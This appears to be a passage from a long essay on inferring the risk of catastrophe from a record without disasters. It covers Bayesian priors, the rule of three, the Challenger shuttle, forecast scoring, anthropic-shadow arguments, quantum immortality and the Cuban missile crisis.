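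We can reproduce these figures with a *beta distribution*, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability. It has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). Roughly speaking, it treats the person's prior knowledge as an imaginary record of a disasters in a + b trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the rule for updating it. After n real trials without a disaster, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n), so the new estimate is

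a / (a + b + n).

Dynomight's 0.637% comes from adding 62 quiet years to an imaginary record of 1.09 wars in 109 years, which gives 1.09/171. The 0.986% estimate comes from adding the same 62 years to a record of about 44 wars in 4,400 years. Nobody has evidence about nuclear war equivalent to 4,400 years of observation, which supports Dynomight's view that the prior should be broad and the estimate should come down a bit. Another 1,000 quiet years would reduce the 0.637% estimate to about 0.09%.

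The broad prior is still a choice, and it strongly affects the estimate when the data contain no disasters. Winkler and colleagues discuss contrast agents, which doctors give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. A common way to express complete ignorance is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. With this prior, the new agent's estimated risk is 1/169, or 0.59%, about four times the old agent's. The estimate is this high because the prior assigns a 50% chance that the new agent harms more than half of all patients, which no doctor would believe.

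Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old agent's risk, and a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. It gives an estimate of 0.022%. A different beta prior with the same average, but whose parameter *a* is 1, gives 0.12%. So two people can agree on the average risk beforehand, see the same 167 patients, and reach estimates that differ by a factor of five.

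### What a clean record rules out

The *rule of three* requires no prior. If n independent trials have produced no disasters, an approximate 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is 3/n. For the contrast agent, the bound is 3/167, or 1.8%.

The rule approximates the risk per trial above which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. If the risk per trial is p, the probability of n safe trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

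Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. They recommend it for groups of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 patients can rule out only a death rate above about 5%.

For small numbers of trials, we have to solve the equation exactly. One safe trial gives an upper bound of 95%, so a driver who overtakes once at a bend and survives has ruled out only risks above that. The driver would need about 60 safe trips in a row to show that the risk is below 1 in 20, and about 300 to show that it is below 1 in 100. Dynomight imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and declares it perfectly safe. Twelve weekends without injury would not rule out a 20% risk per weekend, and there were already good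 reasons to think juggling chainsaws was dangerous.

Using an upper bound as an estimate can be a mistake even for someone who wants to be cautious. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disease. Using the paper's best estimate of 1 in 14,000 gave 5.3%. The upper bound understated the danger to Casey because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of disease.

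The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the risk stays the same. Suppose 60 drivers overtake at the original bend on one afternoon, and all get through. The rule suggests that the risk there is at most 5%. But if a landslip had closed the road, all 60 trips were safe because of the closure, and they show nothing about the risk on an ordinary afternoon. Someone who knows the traffic counts should start to suspect a landslip. If landslips close the road on 1% of afternoons, the 60 safe trips raise the probability of a closure that afternoon to about 18%, while a single safe trip raises it only to 1.05%.

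Another problem arises when the risk changes over time. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence from 1955 and uses the rule of three to put an upper bound of about 4.5% a year on the risk of nuclear war. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 1,000, which he calls "a rare, but not a miraculous, event." At 3% a year it would be 13%. But he also thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in those years. If so, the absence of nuclear war limits the average risk over the period but is weak evidence about the risk in any particular year, including the next one. Hellman still uses a constant risk for the future because nobody can tell when the next dangerous month will come.

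### The odds of trying again

Even someone who knows exactly how risky a gamble was may not know how risky it would be to repeat. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, the first pull carries a risk of 1 in 6. If the player survives and pulls again without spinning the cylinder, the risk rises to 1 in 5, because the safe first pull leaves the bullet in one of the five remaining chambers.

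The physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. He found that NASA officials often accepted a known risk because earlier flights with the same risk had not failed, even when those flights had shown signs of trouble. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

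The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence about whether the managers or the engineers had estimated the risk correctly. The probability of that many safe flights was nearly 100% if the managers were right and 79% if the engineers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate after those flights. The loss of Challenger was a thousand times more probable on the engineers' estimate, so it should have reduced that confidence to about 0.1%. When the possible risks are all small, a single disaster is far more informative than many safe results.

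Both figures were probably too low. After three decades of shuttle flights, NASA analysts used what they had learned since 1981 to recalculate what the risk had been at each stage. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the recalculated risk for the first flight at 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites slightly higher figures from the newspaper Florida Today, with a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. On these figures, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss was only about 7%. But for 24 flights without a loss, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/24, or 1 in 8, so the clean record did not rule out such risks.

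The first shuttle flight landed safely, but estimates of its risk later rose. The safe landing was slight evidence of a lower risk, but the Challenger accident, the loss of Columbia in 2003 and many engineering tests outweighed it. These hindsight estimates come from a model and could also be wrong. They imply 2.6 expected losses over the first 25 flights, and only one occurred. If the estimates are right, the chance of one loss or none was about 25%.

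The shuttle programme's manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time." That may be true of the hindsight estimate of 1 in 12, but it doesn't excuse the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, and he thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets. Benjamin and colleagues mention a 1983 study that put the risk to a shuttle at about 1 in 35. The evidential probability of disaster was therefore much higher than the managers' credence, though lower than the hindsight estimate.

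Past flights were also an unreliable guide to later ones because the risk kept changing. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that it changed in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers, and then dropped after the Challenger accident led to a redesign. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the risk of losing the crew later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the shuttle's external fuel tank, because more debris began to hit the spacecraft. The safe flights before that change were therefore evidence about a safer vehicle than the one that flew afterward.

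### Judging the forecaster

Suppose a cautious adviser says a gamble has a 10% chance of disaster, while a confident adviser says it has none. If no disaster happens, that is only weak evidence that the confident adviser is the better forecaster, because the cautious adviser also thought there was a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

The *Brier score* is a common way to grade forecasts of this kind. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a disaster counts as 1 and a safe result as 0, so lower scores are better. Here the cautious adviser scores 0.01 and the confident adviser scores 0, a very small difference. If disaster had struck, they would have scored 0.81 and 1.

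Now suppose the chance of disaster really was 10%. The cautious adviser was exactly right, but the confident adviser gets the better score nine times out of ten. Over many such gambles, the cautious adviser does slightly better, with an average score of 0.09 against 0.10. After 20 independent gambles, the confident adviser still has a 12% chance of being ahead and a 27% chance of being level. After 100, the chance of being ahead falls to about 2%.

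Bayes' rule gives a similar answer. If one adviser puts the risk at 10% and another at 1%, and we first think the two figures equally likely to be right, a single safe result raises our confidence in the 1% figure from 50% to only 52%.

A surprising outcome is more useful evidence about the odds than an expected one. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that, on the morning of the election, four forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 72%, 91%, 98% and 99% chance of winning. She lost, which gives them Brier scores of 0.52, 0.83, 0.96 and 0.98, where lower is better. The forecaster who said 72% had given her defeat 28 times the probability that the one who said 99% had, so the result is evidence in the first forecaster's favour. But if she had won, the ranking would have been reversed. On a single event, the best score always goes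 to whoever gave the highest probability to what happened, whether or not they had good reason to.

A fairer test needs many forecasts. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) averages Brier scores over many state contests and also checks *calibration*, or whether candidates given, say, a 70% chance win about 70% of the time. But state contests are not independent. A shared cause can make polls in many states wrong in the same direction, and then 50 results provide much less evidence than 50 independent ones would, as with the 60 trips on the afternoon of the landslip. For presidential elections, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*.

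Forecasts of global catastrophe are even harder to grade, since a forecaster who says 1% a year and one who says 0.1% a year will most likely both see nothing happen for the rest of their careers. We can check how well these forecasters predict smaller, more frequent events, but someone who is good at predicting elections may not be good at predicting wars. Otherwise we have to examine their reasons, which we could have done before we knew the outcome.

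## Does it matter that only survivors can ask?

After one safe trip past the quarry, the stranger lowered the estimated risk of a crash from 25.5% to about 17%. Someone could object that the stranger shouldn't have done this, because nobody would have been left to revise the estimate after a fatal crash. The stranger was bound to find that the trip had ended safely, whether the quarry was working or shut, and an observation that could only come out one way seems to carry no information.

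An *observation selection effect* is a limit on what people can observe, set by the conditions under which observers exist. If the objection is sound, we can't treat the 62 years since the Cuban missile crisis as evidence about the risk of a war that would kill everyone, or the 4 billion years of life on Earth as evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that would end all life.

### The firing squad

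The philosopher John Leslie discussed the best-known example in his 1989 book *Universes*. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen, who all fire and miss. The prisoner could reply that if they hadn't missed, there would be no prisoner to wonder about it. Leslie thought this reply was plainly inadequate, and that the prisoner should suspect the marksmen of missing on purpose.

In the early 2000s, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober argued that a prisoner who survives a firing squad learns nothing from surviving about whether the marksmen meant to miss. The prisoner has to allow for the fact that only a living prisoner can observe anything. Given that the prisoner is alive to observe, the probability of observing survival is 1 whether the marksmen missed on purpose or by accident. A bystander, who would have been there either way, does get good evidence of a plot.

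Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober had treated the wrong fact as background knowledge. Before the shots, the prisoner knows only that *if* he observes anything afterwards, he will observe that he is alive. That is true whatever the marksmen intend, and it leaves open whether he will observe anything, so he learns something new by surviving. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, the probability that all fifty do is 1 in 10^50, while survival is almost certain if they meant to miss.

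Weisberg seems to be right, and we can test this with the mixed box of revolvers from the dinner party, where half the guns are empty and half are fully loaded. Suppose each guest who survives has to fire again, and can either keep the same gun or draw another from a similar box. Out of 1,000 guests, about 500 survive the first shot. All 500 survive the second if they keep their guns, but only about 250 do if they draw again. If survival carried no information, the choice wouldn't matter.

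A defender of Sober could still limit the claim to cases in which nobody was around beforehand. The prisoner and the guest were alive before the shots and could have predicted the outcome, but no human was alive to predict whether an asteroid would wipe out our distant ancestors. The dispute about past catastrophes is mostly about cases like the asteroid.

### The anthropic shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years gives us a false sense of security. It doesn't show that catastrophes able to sterilise a planet are rare, because however frequent they were, observers would still find themselves on a planet that had so far escaped. One such catastrophe is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.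 Tegmark and Bostrom thought our survival didn't seem to rule out vacuum decay even if it typically sterilised a region of space every 10,000 years.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age as evidence. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because those planets had the best chance of producing observers before a catastrophe arrived. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Their bound accounts for the selection effect that the safety analysis for the RHIC collider had left out. Assuming that nature triggers these events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, they put the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10^12 per year.

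In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named this problem. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of past catastrophes that no one could find in their own history because they would have left no one to look. We could never discover, for instance, that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth within the last million years. Ćirković and colleagues argue that the shadow makes risk estimates based on the Earth's own record too low, especially for the deadliest events. They exempt estimates that rest on other evidence. For example, astronomers would see gamma-ray bursts in distant galaxies at the same rate whether or not a burst was about to hit us.

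Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used our species' 200,000 years of survival to limit how high the natural risk of extinction could be. If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, we would have had only about a one in a million chance of lasting that long. But they worried that it might take a long safe period to produce anyone able to study the record. Any such observers would find a safe period behind them, however dangerous their world was. They modelled this bias and concluded that it is probably small, as long as observers could have appeared early in the history of the species.

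### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues support their claim with a simple model, which Ćirković (2007) had already used in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. It concerns volcanic eruptions as large as that of Toba, in Sumatra, which some researchers think reduced the human population to about 1,000 people around 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability of such an eruption in a given million years, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption happened, given that we exist, is

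PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the chance of an eruption is P = 0.5 and the chance that people survive one is Q = 0.1. Out of 2,000 planets like ours, 1,000 have an eruption, and people survive on 100 of them. The other 1,000 have no eruption, so 1,100 planets are still inhabited, and 100 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 1 in 2, so Ćirković and colleagues infer that an estimate based on our own past would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

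The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say the historical record can't be trusted at all as a guide to the probability of events that nobody would survive.

The arithmetic is correct, but it derives what survivors should expect to find in their record from a known chance of 1 in 2. Someone who studies a geological record knows what it contains and wants to infer the chance from it.

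### Thomas's reply

Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is irrelevant to estimating risks. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and Thomas thinks it doesn't matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence.

A familiar fishing example seems to show that it does matter, but a variation casts doubt on this. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and she catches only fish longer than that. She learns little or nothing about small fish from her catch. But suppose she also knows that the maker designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The wide holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Her catch in the original version is uninformative because the size of the holes has nothing to do with what lives in the pond, not because she couldn't have caught a small fish, since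 she couldn't have caught one in either version.

Thomas makes a similar point about diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, their long lives are no evidence that the food is healthy. Long lives would be excellent evidence if the researcher had randomly picked ten young people who ate it and all ten had reached 100. Before treating humanity like the centenarians, we have to ask which of these studies our history resembles.

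Thomas imagines Jack, who belongs to a late generation of people on Earth. Before each generation, including the first, there was a chance P of a huge eruption, and any eruption had a known chance of ending all life. Jack learns how often eruptions occurred, and Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to that frequency. Thomas reaches this answer through two other cases.

In one thought experiment, Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays silent. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent eruptions that end all life. If Jacob didn't know how many heads there were, the silence would be evidence that there weren't many. But he has counted them. If there were ten, and the dog had a 10% chance of staying silent at each, the probability of complete silence was 0.1^10, whatever the coin's bias. So the silence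 gives him no further evidence about the bias.

A bark doesn't remove any observers, so Thomas adds Jill, who lives safely on Mars. She studies the Earth's history and would have been there to record the end of life on it, so no part of that history is in shadow for her. She can reason about eruptions just as Jacob reasons about heads. She and Jack know the same facts about volcanoes and the Earth's history, and both know that Jack lives on Earth and Jill on Mars. The only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". It is hard to see how that could be evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so Jack should give the same estimate as Jill.

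Thomas sums up the result in three claims:

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- (B) Given that life has survived, the frequency in the record is evidence for a true rate higher than that frequency.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the record as a whole supports a true rate close to the observed one.

As an example of the cancellation, suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending life. The table compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period.

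| What the observer learns | Probability if the chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Hypothesis it favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both of these | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, ignoring survival | 0.54% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

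The top two rows illustrate (A) and (B). Together they favour 1 in 11 exactly as much as the count of eruptions alone does, which is (C). Ćirković and colleagues went wrong by including the effect in the second row but not the much larger one in the first.

If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find no eruptions. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, which should make us confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, but only because the true chance can't be below zero.

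Thomas finds the same mistake in the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans would at some point become observers, and asked what evidence our survival adds. If we became observers only recently, it adds almost nothing. But surviving 200,000 years to become observers was already strong evidence of a low extinction rate, and their correction discards that evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's method discards evidence too. At 95% confidence, they could rule out only catastrophes that strike more than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas gets a stricter limit, once every 4.5 billion years, from the fact alone that our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years.

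### Which observer am I?

Thomas assumes that Jill should match her credence in an eruption to its chance, as the Principal Principle requires. This assumption is open to dispute because eruptions affect how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about whether that number should affect what someone believes.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who ever exist, or from a narrower group called a *reference class*. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for there being many observers. Suppose the world contains either 10 people or 100, which you think equally likely, and everyone is numbered from 1. You find that you are number 7. Under self-sampling, you had a 1 in 10 chance of being number 7 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so you should now favour the small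 world by ten to one. The *doomsday argument* applies the same reasoning to the human race, so that our early place in history suggests that there won't be many people after us. If you add self-indication, your existence favours the large world by ten to one, because it has ten times as many people you could be. This cancels the effect of learning your number, and each world remains 50% likely.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Self-sampling lets people predict an early end for humanity from little more than the number of people born so far, and self-indication lets them become almost certain that the universe contains many observers without observing it. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that self-indication also gives the wrong answer whenever a person is selected by first selecting a larger set that contains them, such as a world. Thomas avoids the dispute by considering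 only people who know who and where they are, who should match their credences to the known chances. Thomas sees no need to settle what people should think if they have no idea who they are. Readers who reject this approach have a reason to reject the argument about Jill.

But rejecting self-indication brings back very little of the anthropic shadow. Suppose a planet's history has two periods, separated by a catastrophe that has either a 50% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, and we initially think the two figures equally likely. For someone alive in the later period, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 36%. With only one planet, self-sampling and self-indication also give 36%. With two planets that have the same unknown risk, self-indication still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives 39%.

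trammell, an economist affiliated with the institute that published Thomas's paper, considered a two-planet case of this kind on an online forum and denied that the gap is an anthropic shadow. It comes from the doomsday argument. With these numbers, a believer in self-sampling who lived in the *earlier* period would already have put the probability of the higher risk at 57%, because dangerous worlds have fewer people in later periods. Survival then lowers it to 39%. So survival is still evidence of safety on this view, and slightly stronger evidence than usual. A Martian who reasoned the same way would also get the same answer as the people on Earth.

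The full shadow, where survival changes nothing, requires many planets and a very narrow reference class that includes only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some observers will then exist in the later period whichever figure is right, and they will all have a safe past. A guest at the dinner party who reasoned this way would see no point in keeping a gun that hadn't fired. This reference class is hard to justify, and it is hard even to define precisely because the stage might run from the formation of the planet, the origin of life or the first use of language, and each starting point gives a different class.

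### Turchin's defence

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow against an earlier objection based on self-indication, which holds that we are unlikely to live in a world with frequent catastrophes because such worlds contain fewer observers. Turchin replies that dangerous planets may be so common that most observers live on them anyway. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and 10 planets face no danger, about 100 of the dangerous planets survive. An observer is then ten times more likely to live on one of those than on a safe planet.

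This is true, but dangerous planets outnumbered safe ones by a thousand to one at the start. Survival has cut that ratio by a factor of 100, just as ordinary updating would. The estimate is still high because Turchin assumed that most planets are dangerous, not because dead observers can't ask questions. That assumption may well be correct. Turchin suggests that intelligent life may need such impacts, since comets may have brought the Earth its water and the impact that killed the dinosaurs probably cleared the way for mammals. If so, no inhabited planet is free of the danger, and Thomas could accept that as a reason to begin with a higher estimate. Turchin also concedes that self-indication is a strong argument against extreme cases such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

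The balloon in Turchin's title stands for a long-overdue catastrophe that a small human action could set off, as a pin bursts a balloon. The main example is runaway global warming past some unknown threshold. This worry doesn't really depend on the anthropic shadow, because the natural record is weak evidence about human actions that have no precedent in nature, whether or not a disaster would have killed everyone who could read the record.

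Turchin wrote two years before Thomas, and published replies to Thomas seem scarce. Most of the discussion has taken place online. In a forum post also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Rose (2024) was more than 80% confident of ending up in full agreement with Thomas. akarlin (2025) still applied the idea to world politics in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, which one reader called a belief in "literal magic". The criticism is fair if people talk as though the shadow protects civilisation, because a selection effect can't prevent future dangers and could at most hide past ones from us.

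### Would nuclear war have removed the observers?

The argument from the shadow is weaker still for nuclear war, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who knew it had happened. So someone asking about the Cold War could have found that it had led to nuclear war.

Suppose that a nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening and would have left one-fifth as many people able to ask about it. Across many such histories, half would be peaceful, and that half would contain five times as many people able to ask as the half with a war. About 83% of them would look back on peace and 17% on a war. Even someone who thinks selection effects matter should therefore treat a peaceful past as informative.

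Turchin grants that a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, but argues that the number of "qualified observers", meaning people who understand questions about selection effects, is what matters. A war would destroy the main universities, so Turchin thinks we can treat it as equivalent to the extinction of these observers. This seems arbitrary, because a farmer who survived a nuclear war could know that the risk had been real without understanding selection effects.

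Turchin still treats the peaceful decades as evidence. If the median wait for a nuclear war is 10, 100 or 1,000 years, the probability of 75 years of peace is about 0.6%, 59% or 95% respectively. Peace therefore counts heavily against 10 years and slightly favours 1,000 years over 100. Turchin nevertheless prefers 100, arguing that if the wait were usually 1,000 years, it would be surprising to find ourselves so near the start. This is the doomsday argument again, and people who reject self-sampling have no reason to accept it.

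Tegmark and Bostrom left nuclear war out of their calculation. Their limit applies only to natural catastrophes and to accelerator disasters that nature could also cause, and no natural process resembles a missile crisis.

### When every outcome happens

The gambles discussed so far each had a single outcome. Under the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics, based on work the physicist Hugh Everett published in 1957, a gamble that depends on a quantum event has all its possible outcomes. When a radium atom might decay, the world divides into branches, and the atom decays in some but not in others. The theory is deterministic because its laws fix the whole set of branches in advance.

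Every branch has a *weight*, which physicists calculate from the quantum state, and the weights add up to 1. The branches in which a given radium atom decays within a year have a total weight of roughly 0.0004, the same number as the chance of decay on other interpretations. An event with just two outcomes can have weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so weight can't be found by counting branches. On this theory, the objective risk of a disaster is most naturally the total weight of the branches in which it happens.

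Critics doubt that weights count as probabilities when every outcome is certain to occur. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) reports an active debate about whether many-worlds can explain the *Born rule*, the standard rule for calculating quantum probabilities. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace have argued that a rational person who accepts the theory will bet according to the weights, as other people bet according to chances.

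Suppose a radioactive source controls a gate that lets a car out towards the blind bend, and the branches in which the gate opens have a total weight of 0.05. A driver overtakes and gets through. If many-worlds is true, the crash happened in other branches, so the sceptic can't argue that it never happened and therefore had a probability of zero. The Trinity test is different because whether the atmosphere could ignite depended on the laws of physics, which are the same in every branch. So it didn't ignite in any of them, except perhaps in branches whose total weight is too small to matter.

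Some people have drawn a much more comforting conclusion from the theory. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) describes a person shut in a box with a gun controlled by a quantum particle. At regular intervals, the gun either fires and kills the person or does nothing, then resets. After ten rounds there are 1,024 worlds, and the person is alive in only one of them. Since nobody can experience being dead, the argument goes, the person will only experience the branch in which they survive, and should enter the box certain of surviving. According to a biography by Eugene Shikhovtsev, Everett, who died in our branch in 1982 at age 51, believed that his theory guaranteed him immortality.

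Most recent writers on the argument reject it, even among those who accept many-worlds. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls it a dangerous mistake based on misunderstanding how probabilities relate to a deterministic theory. Weisberg's point about the firing squad helps show where the mistake is. Before the first round, the person in the box knows that *if* they experience anything after the tenth, it will be survival. It doesn't follow that they should expect to experience anything. If each outcome has a weight of one half, the branch with a survivor has a weight of 1/1,024 after ten rounds, and in every other branch a friend who opens the box finds a body. People who want to go on living, or who care about the friend, have the same reasons to stay out of the box as they would in a single world.

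The survivors' road illustrates the same point without quantum mechanics. Every outcome happens there too, spread across 1,000 drivers instead of branches, and everyone in the café is alive. Their survival is a bad reason to tell the next driver that overtaking is safe. Real accidents are also less clear-cut than the gun in the box. Many people survive crashes with serious injuries, and the argument doesn't show that the surviving branches are pleasant.

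Someone who survives ten rounds has gained evidence that the gun is broken, but hasn't learned that they are immortal. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance beforehand that the gun could never fire. Ten silent rounds raise that to about 91%. If we go by branch weights, the silent rounds don't favour many-worlds over a single world, because a working gun has the same 1 in 1,024 probability of staying silent in both.

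A similar idea circulated in 2008, when a series of faults delayed the Large Hadron Collider. As Turchin recounts, some people suggested that the machine would destroy the world if it worked, so only observers in branches where it kept breaking down would survive to notice the faults. Engineers then fixed it, and it ran for about ten years without destroying the world.

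## How close did the Cuban missile crisis come to nuclear war, and how can anyone know?

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to nuclear war, but that single outcome is weak evidence of how likely war was. Historians also have secretly recorded tapes of the American meetings, some Soviet records and the recollections of people on both sides, but they still disagree about how close the crisis came to war.

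The Soviet Union had secretly begun installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of the United States. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, recounts what followed. On 22 October, President John F. Kennedy revealed the missiles on television and announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba, with an invasion as a possible next step. More than 100,000 American combat troops gathered in south Florida. On 28 October, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

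### What the participants thought the odds were

The American participants gave very different estimates, several of which Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, has collected.

| Person | Estimate | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kennedy | Odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even" | A 1965 book by his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen |
| Robert McNamara, defence secretary | Feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night" | His own 1986 book |
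| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | No "real risk of a nuclear exchange" | A 1989 book by James Blight and David Welch |
| McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser | "One in 100" | A 1997 magazine article |

These estimates don't all describe the same event. Kennedy's odds were for war, while Dillon was talking about a nuclear exchange. Bundy's figure may also have been for a nuclear exchange. In that case, he and Kennedy could both have been right only if a war between the superpowers had a 2–3% chance of going nuclear.

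It also matters when people made their estimates. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) dates Kennedy's odds to the crisis itself, but Hellman describes them as a later estimate. Someone who estimates a risk after everyone is safe may find it hard to ignore the outcome. Participants also sometimes had reasons to play down or exaggerate the danger. The secret tapes of Kennedy's meetings are better evidence of what people believed at the time. Blight used them to reconstruct what the participants feared and, according to Katzenstein, concluded that Kennedy, McNamara and others felt they were being drawn into a conflict they might not be able to stop.

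Some well-informed outsiders were much calmer. The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, expected Khrushchev to suffer a humiliating defeat and could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious. Shortly after the crisis, the film director Stanley Kubrick asked him for a plausible way a nuclear war might start, and Schelling could not think of one.

### What Washington did not know

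At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been in Cuba during the crisis, four times as many as the Americans had thought, and that they had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. He was so stunned that he had to grab the table. He said that if the United States had invaded, there would have been a "99 percent probability" of nuclear war.

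That figure is conditional on an invasion, so it is not an estimate of how likely the crisis was to end in nuclear war. But an invasion was a real possibility. Hellman points out that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. They had a week to reconsider because Kennedy had pressed newspapers to keep the crisis secret. One draft of his televised speech announced that the air strikes had already taken place.

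McNamara's figure also assumes that Soviet troops would have used their tactical weapons. The historian Sergey Radchenko is more doubtful in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Incomplete evidence suggests that on 22 October Moscow explicitly prohibited its commander in Cuba, Issa Pliyev, from using any nuclear weapons. The argument that he previously had permission to use tactical ones relies on an unsigned, unsent draft order from September. Katzenstein, however, writes that the local commander, not Moscow, controlled these weapons for several days. Both accounts may be partly right, since Pliyev may have had the ability to use the weapons but not permission.

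The Americans also didn't know that each of the four Soviet diesel submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo. The US Navy was hunting these submarines and dropping small explosive charges to signal them to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) publishes American naval records of the hunt.

People still dispute what happened on one of the submarines, B-59, on the night of 27 October. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington, has compiled the main accounts. A Russian journalist made the story public in 1995 after interviewing Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a detailed version in 2012. By his account, B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and gunfire.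 The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started, so he ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway down from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower. He saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

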